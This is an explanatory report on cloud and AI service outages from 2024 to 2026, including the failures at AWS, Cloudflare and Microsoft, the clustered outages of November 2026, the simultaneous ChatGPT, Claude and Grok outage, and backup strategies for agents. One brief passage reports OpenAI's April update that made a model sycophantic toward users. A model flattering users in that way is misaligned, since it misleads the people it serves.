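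Security updates present a different problem, because while an operator tests a patch on one percent of its machines, the other 99 percent remain unprotected. Suppose an update has one chance in 10,000 of crashing every computer that installs it, and attackers break into one unprotected computer in a million each hour. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, an hour's trial prevents about 100 times as much harm as it causes. The operator could wait about 100 hours before the delay did more harm than good. But if a fast-spreading attack reaches one unprotected computer in a thousand each hour, an hour's delay does ten times as much harm as it prevents. Cloud companies face the same choice with urgent configuration changes.

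CrowdStrike treated all its pattern files as urgent, although the one that caused the crashes was meant to gather information about possible new techniques. Delaying that file by an hour would probably have harmed its customers very little.

### What the companies changed

CrowdStrike fixed each fault that had led to the crash. It made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, corrected the number of values, and added tests that put a specific value in every field. It also began testing each new pattern file separately and releasing it to successively larger groups, with a waiting period between them. Customers can now decide when and where these files install. An airline could update half of its check-in computers a few hours before the rest, so that a bad file would leave the second half working.

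CrowdStrike said the same failure could not happen again, which is probably right, since any one of several repairs would stop it. It is harder to tell whether the new release process would catch a different fault. The mismatch was in use for almost five months before anything triggered it, so a long period without a crash would not prove much. The number of bad files CrowdStrike stopped at an early stage would be better evidence. Customers can now delay updates, which could also weaken the process if most of them wait for others to go first.

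OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. This addresses its mistake in April, when it released the update despite testers' doubts because the trial results were favourable. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates and let volunteers try some models before release. The volunteers may help less than the other measures, since they may enjoy the same flattery as the users in the April trial. Outsiders rarely learn when a company blocks a release, so they cannot easily judge how well the new rules work.

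In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve its users. Between March 4 and April 20, 2026, three more changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. These changes were to the product built around the model, not to the servers, so they do not directly test the 2025 promises. But users again noticed the decline before Anthropic could reproduce it.

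Anthropic made one of the three changes deliberately, lowering the default amount of reasoning on March 4 to make Claude Code faster. It reversed the decision on April 7 after users complained. The bug that discarded reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff, and it lasted 15 days. The last change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic had tested for weeks without seeing any harm. After the release, a wider set of tests showed a 3 percent drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

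Many of Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public (InfoQ, 2026), so their experience was a poor guide to what customers had. An outside user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code before studying it properly. She could detect a gradual change because she compared thousands of sessions, whereas someone using the tool for an afternoon would see only a few.

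Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version and that it will add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also tested its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug that discarded reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew that those changes were faulty, so the test does not show how often the reviewer would wrongly flag harmless ones.

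## Cloud outages from October 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic's bugs in 2025 were in the servers that run Claude, but a fault elsewhere can also stop an AI service. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, their phone first looks up the service's internet address. The question then usually passes through a network that filters out attacks. The service checks who the user is and fetches earlier messages from a database before the model runs, often on servers rented from a cloud provider.

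Suppose a chatbot needs five parts (address lookup, filtering, login, database and model). Each works 99.9 percent of the time and fails independently of the others. All five are working at once about 99.5 percent of the time, so the chatbot is down for about 44 hours a year. The model accounts for only about nine of those hours. A software agent that reads email or books flights depends on even more parts.

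### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, groups its data centres into regions. The most popular is Northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025). Many programs there, including many of Amazon's own systems, keep their data in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, DynamoDB's main address in the region disappeared from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book.

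Amazon updates these addresses automatically, because DynamoDB's traffic goes through a large and changing set of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of process that do this. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for where traffic should go, and three Enactors put the plans into effect. The Enactors run independently in separate parts of the region, so that the work continues if one of them fails. That night two of them interfered with each other:

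- One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
- Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
- The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had made its check at the start and did not repeat it.
- The second Enactor finished and deleted all plans much older than its own, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use. This left the address record empty.

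Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. After the deletion, no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Amazon ran several Enactors in case one failed, but this fault could not have happened with only one.

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the record by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. More than 80 percent of the disruption came after the repair.

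Much of the delay was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Servers that were already running kept working. However, the system that manages the underlying physical machines has to check in with each one every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Without these check-ins, its leases on the machines expired, and Amazon cannot start a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the region, but there were so many that requests timed out before it could complete them.

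Suppose such a system handles 100 requests a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It can clear a queue of 1,000, but in a queue of 5,000 most requests expire before their turn and have to rejoin it. Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting parts of the system to empty the queues, and by 5:28 it had renewed all the leases.

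New virtual servers could then start, but many had no working network connection at first because the system that configures connections had its own backlog. This caused automatic health checks on Amazon's load balancers to give wrong results, and the load balancers began to take healthy equipment out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off this automatic *failover* (switching work to a backup when something fails) to bring the equipment back. A chatbot that had enough servers already running and did not need DynamoDB might have kept running overnight, but it could not reliably have added servers for the morning's traffic.

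Some effects of the outage reached beyond Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though the copies in different regions fell out of sync. Some customers could not log in to Amazon's management console for other regions. In every region, the data-analysis service Redshift turned away some users because it looked up their permissions in Northern Virginia. Amazon's support site moved to another region as designed, but then locked customers out because an account system returned wrong information. Amazon had designed the site to ignore that system only if it failed to respond.

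InfoQ reports that the outage set off a debate over whether customers should spread their work across several regions or leave the public cloud. Switching to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, would not have helped right away. The following week Azure had an outage of more than eight hours that affected at least one airline, an airport and a telecommunications company, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

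### A file that reached every Cloudflare machine

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. One of its filters, a small machine-learning model, estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads its list of features, the traits it should consider, from a file that Cloudflare updates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. Cloudflare distributes the file quickly because bots change tactics quickly. CrowdStrike rushed out its pattern files for much the same reason.

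At 11:05 UTC on November 18, 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database that produces a file of features for its traffic-handling software. The query that generates the file then found a second set of tables and listed features repeatedly (Cloudflare, 2025). The software had reserved memory for 200 features. The usual file had about 60, so twice as many would have fit, but the bad file had more than 200. The newest version of the software could not handle the excess and returned error pages.

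Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to recognise. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the change, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staff suspected an attack, especially as Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time. The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Cloudflare stopped distributing new files at 14:24, had most traffic flowing by 14:30 and finished recovering at 17:06. If it had also sent the file to a few machines first, the errors would probably have affected only those machines.

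ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks, found that many services that depend on Cloudflare were returning errors within minutes. OpsTree's *Technical Post-Incident Review* lists ChatGPT, X and Spotify among them, and the technology site BestHub also lists Claude and the AI search service Perplexity. The AI models were probably still running, since the fault lay between the models and their users. Some visitors to affected sites saw a message telling them to unblock Cloudflare's challenge page, which checks that a visitor is human. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude could have met the same error, although OpenAI and Anthropic train and run their models separately.

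Most of Cloudflare's own customers also could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because its login page used the same human check. A company that wanted to route its visitors around Cloudflare may have had no quick way to do so unless someone there was already logged in.

Some customers still used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block suspected bots therefore blocked real people too, while sites that did not use the scores were unaffected. Running two versions at once spared some customers, but both versions went wrong because they read the same file.

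Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customer data. It had another outage in February 2026, when a cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to Cloudflare, a quarter of the total, and that the disruption lasted six hours. Amazon's empty record had also come from an automatic cleanup that deleted something still in use.

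### Microsoft's day without email

On Thursday, November 12, 2026, people around the world began to lose access to Exchange Online, which holds email and calendars for organisations that use Microsoft 365. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the outage began at 16:20 UTC, late morning in New York, and its effects lasted until 16:10 the next day. A 99.9 percent uptime guarantee allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, so 23 hours and 50 minutes would use up the allowance for 33 months.

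Some users were without email for less time. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email was interrupted for nearly 18 hours. Microsoft declared the incident resolved early on November 14, after clearing the backlog of messages.

The fault was in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online. Microsoft had updated them in July, and the update contained a defect that caused *lock contention* (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). A lock lets only one task at a time use a piece of shared data while other tasks wait. A processor with more cores runs more tasks at once, so more of them wait for the same lock. Under heavy load, the waiting tasks used up the servers' memory and processing power.

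Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. That is usually cautious, since weaker machines tend to fail first, but this defect was worse on powerful ones. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so a staged rollout lasting days or weeks would not have revealed the defect.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version dated November 20, lists three conditions that exposed the defect. Maintenance had reduced the number of servers in use, traffic from Teams had shifted to the Exchange gateways, and usage in North America was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says the servers would have handled the load without the defect.

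Suppose, for example, that ordinary traffic uses half of the gateways' capacity, Teams adds a fifth to that traffic, the peak hour adds another tenth, and the defect makes a server seize up at 75 percent of its capacity. These numbers are assumptions, but the preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14 percent. When the missing capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak hour coincide, each server runs at about 77 percent, but with any two of them it stays at 70 percent or below, so it takes all three to cause an outage.

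When one server stops responding, its traffic moves to the others and pushes them further over the limit. In this example, once half the servers are out, the rest receive traffic equal to 132 percent of their capacity, which is too much even for a server without the defect. In the real outage, more than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding within two hours. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic made them fail again. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that safeguards meant to confine the trouble to one region also failed, and *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) also lists a failed containment system among the causes.

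Turning some users away early might have kept the rest connected. If each server in the example had refused traffic above 70 percent of its capacity, about 9 percent of requests would have failed at the start and the collapse would not have begun.

Microsoft could not quickly restore the previous software because its usual tools for reversing a change did not work on a defect that was several months old. Engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier state.

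### Whom the Microsoft outage affected

Exchange Online's failure left 450 million users without email, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). In the United States, courts postponed cases and several local governments reported problems, according to *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026). British pharmacists warned of slower prescriptions, and the shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext had trouble with their communications. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) includes reports of disruption to the Japanese government's systems and of doctors who could not message patients about changes to their medication.

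Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, also lost some of its functions because it reads data from users' Exchange mailboxes. No fault in the model caused this. Agents that sort a company's email or arrange its meetings through Exchange would have failed in the same way, whichever provider's model they used.

Haranas names OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. They probably had trouble as users of Microsoft's office software, because Microsoft's list of affected services includes email, documents and Copilot but not the servers it rents to AI companies. Haranas naming them is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT or Claude failed.

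The outage also weakened defences against attack. Microsoft's tool for removing malicious emails after delivery ran late because it lacked current threat information, and some users could bypass the check on suspicious links, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Microsoft found that no business email was permanently lost, but some messages to personal accounts inactive for more than 30 days expired and went back to their senders.

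*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna apologised to customers and attributed the outage to "three main factors". The company's account changed over eight days. On November 13 it blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity and a recent network change, and denied that increased traffic was the cause. Its preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem the day before, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance and includes peak traffic among the triggers. Companies often revise their first explanations as engineers learn more, so the causes that officials suggested for other outages that week warrant caution.

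A commentator quoted by Tsai blamed the departure of experienced engineers who had built Microsoft's systems. That could help explain the slow recovery, but Microsoft's reports give technical causes and don't establish whether the departures played a part. Nick Heer, another writer in Tsai's collection, pointed out that investors had barely reacted and that Microsoft was unlikely to lose many customers. If so, Microsoft has little commercial reason to prevent the next outage, beyond the direct cost of handling it.

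### Six days of outages

Other large organisations had outages during Microsoft's recovery and in the days after it. On Friday, November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for about four hours, and airlines cancelled 12,462 flights. The FAA called the equipment old and unstable. It initially pointed to two sites, including one in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said routers had become overloaded with data. L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

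On Monday, many JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money, and people at other banks had trouble with payments to and from Chase. On Tuesday, Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store had problems. The table gives the causes that the organisations or officials have stated.

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | Stated cause | Evidence of a hurried security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft | Defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | The update had run for over three months |
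| 13 | Workday, which runs personnel software | Unintended link between its backup environment and live databases | None |
| 13 | FAA | Router problem | None; a contractor was installing new equipment |
| 16 | United Airlines | Technical fault, no details | Unknown |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in the bank's own systems | Unknown |
| 17 | Apple | Faulty internal update | Possible, but Apple did not state the update's purpose |
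| 17 | National Security Agency | Technical fault, no details | Unknown |

Officials ruled out cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on November 17 that authorities believed the outages happened because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Senator Mark Warner also blamed organisations' rush to keep up with AI tools, which now find flaws faster than companies can fix them. AI models have indeed found thousands of vulnerabilities in recent months. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, said that firms often install fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems. His worry is reasonable, though his company could gain business from it.

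Mark Giles, research director at the company that owns the outage tracker Downdetector, called the outages "a bit of a coincidence" and saw nothing linking them. Downdetector counts user complaints and defines a large outage as one that brings more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day. It records slightly more than one large outage a week on average, but that week it recorded four.

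If large outages happened independently at a rate of 1.2 a week, about 3 percent of weeks, or one or two a year, would have four or more. Downdetector recorded at least three such weeks in the past year, including Christmas week and a week in June, which each had more than four outages. That is slightly more clustering than chance would usually produce, but three weeks are too few to show a common cause. Downdetector's numbers also cannot show why a service failed.

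A rush to patch could cause a cluster of outages even among companies that share no software. Suppose 200 large companies each install one risky patch a month, and one patch in a hundred causes a serious outage. That makes two outages a month on average, or about one every two weeks. If a newly discovered flaw leads all the companies to install their monthly patches in the same week, both outages would fall in that week, and there would be four if hurried testing also doubled the chance of a fault.

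If Clayton's explanation is right, outages should become more common as AI finds more flaws, unless companies get better at testing. Downdetector's data for the United States and Britain show that, excluding the pandemic years, large outages have fallen since about 2022, and the total for the 30 days before Gioino's report was typical. This is some evidence against Clayton's explanation, though a recent rise could be too small to see yet.

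The stated causes are stronger evidence. Microsoft's defect was already old by November, the FAA's trouble involved equipment, and Workday's involved its backup. That leaves Apple, Chase, United and the National Security Agency as possible cases, but nobody has published evidence of a rushed security patch at any of them. Microsoft may also have hurried its July update, though it attributes the missed defect to its choice of test machines. Rushed patching is a plausible explanation for some of the outages, but so far nobody has proven it for any of them.

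Companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing what each faulty update was for, when they received it and how long they tested it. No American agency publishes a running count of outages, and companies disclose their own one at a time, if at all.

### What each outage had in common

The three large cloud outages differed in what the victims shared, and so in what would have protected them.

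| Outage | What customers shared | Reach | Who was mostly spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | One region's database address and control systems | Mainly Northern Virginia, with some login problems elsewhere | Customers with copies in other regions and their own way to log in |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A configuration file sent to every machine | Worldwide | Sites on the older software that did not use bot scores |
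| Microsoft, November 2026 | Gateways with the same defect, which took on one another's traffic | 74 countries and territories | Organisations that ran Exchange on their own machines |

Using a second region would have helped many of Amazon's customers but none of Cloudflare's, because Cloudflare's file went to every region. Organisations that ran their own Exchange servers escaped the Microsoft outage, although they also used Microsoft's software. If a patch deadline did link some of the November outages, companies could fail in the same week even if they had different software, suppliers and buildings.

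Some faults are more local. In October 2026 an underground cable fault cut power to one of Google's three data-centre zones in London, and problems at customers including HSBC, Lloyds and Royal Mail lasted about six hours, according to Haranas. A customer can guard against such a fault by using other buildings, provided its systems can run without the first one. A backup can also do harm if it has an unintended connection to the live system, as in Workday's outage.

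Safety checks can also rely on the faulty output they are meant to catch. In another Microsoft outage, in July 2026, software that turned maintenance requests into instructions for machines wrongly included extra devices. According to Messageware, a safety check then examined those instructions and allowed the work to begin. CrowdStrike's validator failed in a similar way in 2024.

All three providers also had trouble with queues after they found or repaired the original fault. Amazon's lease requests expired while they waited, Cloudflare's dashboard failed a second time under a backlog of logins, and Microsoft's restarted servers failed under the waiting traffic. AI agents could make such queues worse if they repeat failed requests every few seconds, while many people would give up and try again later. An agent that doubles its waiting time after each failure, starting at one second, sends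 about 12 requests in an hour, compared with 720 at five-second intervals.

Amazon has promised to limit incoming work based on queue length and to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. Cloudflare plans more switches that can turn off a faulty feature across its whole network. Such a switch could have ended the November 2025 outage sooner once engineers knew the cause. But a mistaken command to turn off a security filter would also take effect everywhere at once. Microsoft's repairs will continue into 2027, and some have no date yet.

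## The day ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together

On the morning of September 3, 2026, three competing AI services had outages. Anthropic's Claude returned errors for nearly three hours, and Grok, from SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, was down for about three and a half. During both outages, some people also could not use OpenAI's ChatGPT for 34 minutes. Nobody has found a single fault that explains all three outages, whereas engineers traced the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 to one. Claude and Grok may have failed together because Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, while ChatGPT probably had a separate fault.

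### One morning in Pacific time

The Claude times below come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and from Anthropic's status notices, copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The ChatGPT times come mainly from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the Grok times from Android Authority, which tracked user complaints, and Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026).

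| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:00 | Users begin to report trouble with Grok |
| 6:23 | Claude's errors begin |
| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins, according to SpaceXAI |
| 6:41 | Anthropic announces that it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | ChatGPT's errors begin |
| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix |
| 8:25 | All but two of the affected Claude models have recovered |
| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
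| 9:55 | OpenAI declares its incident over |
| 10:07 | Grok is working again |

It is unclear whether Claude or Grok failed first, because users complained about Grok half an hour before its outage officially began. Anthropic had a separate fault in one model, Sonnet 5, from 5:37 to 5:56, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

Ticong calculates that all three services had trouble at once for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. This assumes that ChatGPT's errors continued after OpenAI's fix. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) dates OpenAI's first notice to 7:43 and its fix to 8:17, so if the fix ended the errors, the overlap was only 34 minutes. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) gives 7:58 and 8:50 for an incident of the same name. Xinhua reports a later period of errors at ChatGPT, but this may be the same incident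 with different times.

Google's Gemini may also have failed. Complaints about it rose and then fell, but Google never reported an outage (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*).

### What the companies explained

SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" but did not identify the fault. It apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Elon Musk promised corrective action, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

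An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that an "infrastructure issue" had caused a partial outage. Anthropic found the cause within 18 minutes of the first errors but did not disclose it. It had been more open in March, when it explained in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) that a network problem had disrupted communication between parts of its system and that it had moved the work to healthy machines.

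OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's trouble to "a routing error", meaning requests went to the wrong place. Of the three companies, only OpenAI seems to have published a fuller write-up since. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic blamed an outside company when WIRED asked for comment.

An ordinary cloud failure probably didn't cause all three outages. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

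The evidence that Memphis caused Claude's errors is circumstantial. Anthropic is a compute partner of SpaceXAI, the two outages began within half an hour of each other, and Claude failed only partially, as it might if Anthropic had lost one of several sites. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) mentions error messages that indicate overloaded servers, which would also fit a loss of capacity, but this detail is in an AI-written summary and not in Anthropic's notices. SpaceXAI may have been apologising to someone other than Anthropic. The link is likely, but only Anthropic or SpaceXAI could confirm it.

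### A competitor as landlord

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro. The price is $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. Its chips did not match those in SpaceX's other data centres, and signals between the sites took too long.

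If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok's models presumably run somewhere else, which makes the September 3 outage harder to explain as the failure of one building that housed both Claude and Grok. A fault that stopped both would have to be in something the sites share, such as a power supply, a network or the staff who run them. SpaceXAI's phrase "compute center" could also cover more than one building.

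Whatever caused the failures that morning, the contract makes Claude and Grok less independent than they look, because SpaceX operates the machines for all of Grok and part of Claude. A similar dependency caused several Cloudflare services to fail in June 2025, when a Google Cloud outage disabled storage they relied on (Tauschek, 2026, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*).

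A landlord that is also a competitor could be tempted to repair its own service first. There is no sign that SpaceXAI did so on September 3, since Claude recovered 51 minutes before Grok, though Anthropic may have managed this by moving work elsewhere. SpaceX also has a strong reason to treat Anthropic well, because it would lose $15 billion a year if Anthropic left. The rent for three hours is only about $5 million, so even a full refund for the time lost would be small next to the contract.

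Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing Memphis would not stop Claude altogether. The effect on users would depend on how busy the other sites are. Suppose Memphis supplies a fifth of Anthropic's capacity. If Claude normally uses 70 percent of the total, the remaining sites could handle every request by running at about 88 percent of their capacity. If it normally uses 90 percent, demand would be about 112 percent of their capacity, and about one request in nine would fail. Adding a site therefore protects users only if Anthropic leaves some of its capacity idle, which is expensive with AI chips.

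Customers cannot do this calculation because Anthropic does not announce which models run where. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses cannot judge how likely a joint failure is to recur unless the providers explain the cause.

### Users with nowhere to go

ITPro also describes a theory that spread on X. When Claude and Grok went down, so many of their users may have switched to ChatGPT that it failed too. If so, an outage at one company could spread to another through their users, even if the companies shared no building or software.

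A large provider might handle 800 requests a second with capacity for 1,000, while a small one handles 200 with capacity for 250. Both normally run at 80 percent of capacity. If the small provider fails, all of its users can move to the large one, which will be full but still working. If the large provider fails, the small one has room for only 50 more requests a second, so it will be overloaded if more than one in 16 of the large provider's users switch to it.

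Users leaving a failed service are much more likely to overload the others when the largest service fails first. But on September 3, the largest was ChatGPT, with more than 900 million weekly users earlier in 2026, and it failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok. Displaced users are a somewhat more plausible cause for the failure of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which went down along with ChatGPT. A programming agent can use as much computing as many people chatting, so a modest number of developers leaving Claude Code could add a heavy load.

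The error messages are also evidence against the theory. IsDown's users saw "404" errors, which a server sends when it cannot find the requested page. These fit a routing error better than an overload, which is more likely to make a server answer slowly, not answer at all or return a busy message.

Such errors can cause outages without an outside trigger, as happened twice at OpenAI in July 2026. On July 14, OpenAI changed how it distributed web traffic and accidentally overloaded a small group of servers, which made ChatGPT's website unavailable to some users for about 40 minutes. On July 25, according to OpenAI, another routing change was incompatible with an internal service, so people could not log in. A surge in traffic could have made either outage worse.

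Gemini's failures fit the theory of displaced users better than ChatGPT's do. Tauschek reports that outside monitors detected failed requests to Gemini from about 7:45 to 8:15, almost exactly when ChatGPT was down. The monitors tested Gemini directly, so these failures weren't just frustrated people reporting every chatbot as broken. But the tests used the connection meant for other companies' programs, where a rush of people opening the Gemini app might not show up.

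Software that switches providers automatically could quickly spread a failure from one provider to another. Many businesses send their requests through an *AI gateway*, software that passes each request to one of several companies' models. In the example above, suppose a fifth of the large provider's traffic comes through gateways that all use the small provider as their backup. When the large provider fails, 160 extra requests a second reach the small one within moments, more than three times what it can absorb. People would switch more gradually, and many would wait or give up. The more businesses automate their backups, the more likely one provider's failure is to overload another, unless the gateways spread their traffic or limit how fast they send it.

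Something like this may have happened on June 4, 2024. ChatGPT was down from 7:33 to 10:17 a.m. Pacific time, and Claude and Perplexity also failed but recovered sooner, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). That time the largest service was among the first to fail. Kowatek's *AI apocalypse?* reports that Perplexity's website displayed a message saying it had "reached our capacity". Perplexity may have displayed this message for any fault, so it is weak evidence at most.

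Traffic records could settle whether displaced users overloaded ChatGPT. If they did, requests should have risen well above normal before 7:43, with many from people who rarely used ChatGPT or had just received an error from Claude. Gateway companies could check for people switching, because they see both the failed request to Claude and the new one to ChatGPT. The theory is wrong if OpenAI changed its routing at 7:43 while traffic was normal.

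### How surprising was the overlap?

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours over 90 days and Claude's website for about 13. If ChatGPT had eight one-hour outages and Claude had four of about three hours, all at random and independently, a ChatGPT outage would overlap a Claude outage about once in four years. But outages probably cluster in the hours when traffic is high and engineers are making changes. If they all fell in the same third of the day, an overlap would occur about once in 16 months. LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) reports that the two had also been down together on April 20, 2026. Chance could therefore easily explain why ChatGPT failed during Claude's outage.

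Coincidence is a weaker explanation for Claude and Grok, because their outages also began at nearly the same time. If Grok has as many outages as Claude in this example, an outage at each would start within half an hour of the other by chance about once in 33 years, or once in 11 years if all outages fall in the same third of the day. These figures rest on guesses about how often each service fails, but the contrast makes a shared cause in Memphis considerably more plausible than one that also affected OpenAI.

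### Ookla's count of bad days

Simultaneous outages like these are more likely to happen by chance if individual services fail often, and one measurement suggests that they do. Ookla, which owns Downdetector, studied reports from American users between January 1, 2025, and April 16, 2026. It counted a day as seriously disrupted if a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026 across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026).

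Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Most of the increase therefore comes from one very fast-growing service. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude had almost no Downdetector reports until mid-July 2025 and nearly 315,000 in the first quarter of 2026.

This growth distorts the measure. A service with ten times as many users will get about ten times as many complaints from an equally serious fault. About 196 of the study's 471 days came before Claude's reports began in earnest. If Ookla took the median over the whole study, Claude's median would be roughly the 40th quietest of the remaining 275 days, a low threshold for a busy service in 2026. ChatGPT's median was much higher, between about 1,200 and 2,200 reports a day, so it could receive 10,000 complaints in a day without that day being counted.

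ChatGPT's median daily count fell from 2,157 reports in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, although it had gained users. It still had the largest spikes, including about 68,000 reports on December 2, 2025. The rise from six to 51 is therefore good evidence that Claude's users had more problems than before, but it does little to show that AI services in general became eight times less reliable.

User reports don't show what caused a disruption, and a single bad hour can make a whole day count as bad. Ookla also counted each service separately, so the total does not show how often services fail together. If bad days were independent, Gemini would have been free of serious disruption on about 36 of Claude's 39 bad days, and a Claude customer with Gemini as a backup would usually have had a working service.

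### Switching an agent to another model

The downtime figures support keeping a backup, even after September 3. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, they would be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days. The September 3 overlap alone lasted at least 34 minutes. But assuming no other overlap occurred in those 90 days, ChatGPT was available for more than 11 of Claude's 13 hours of downtime, even if the September 3 overlap lasted the full 93 minutes.

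A second provider also helps when the first provider's own backups cannot fix a fault. On November 21, 2026, OpenAI's maintenance work disabled both backup copies of the database it uses to check users' identities. Up to 75 percent of requests failed during the 211-minute outage (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests*). The models still worked, but customers who depended on OpenAI could not reach them.

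Failover is easiest for a single question, because a gateway can send the same text to a second model and return its answer, and the user may not notice. It is much harder for a software agent in the middle of a task.

An agent's *state* is the information it needs to continue a task, such as its plan, the files it has changed and the results it has received. If the state is stored only with the provider that failed, the replacement model has to start again. Tauschek advises businesses to keep drafts, tool results and the progress of each task on systems outside the model provider. Regular copies of the state, called checkpoints, let another model resume from the last completed step.

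A checkpoint does not prevent an agent from doing something twice. Suppose an agent pays for a flight and its provider fails before the agent can record the payment. The backup agent finds no record of the payment and pays again. The usual remedy is to attach a unique number to each action, so that the airline can recognise the second request as a repeat and ignore it. This works only if the airline's system checks the number. Where the receiving system does not, as with email, the agent or a person has to check whether the action was already done before continuing.

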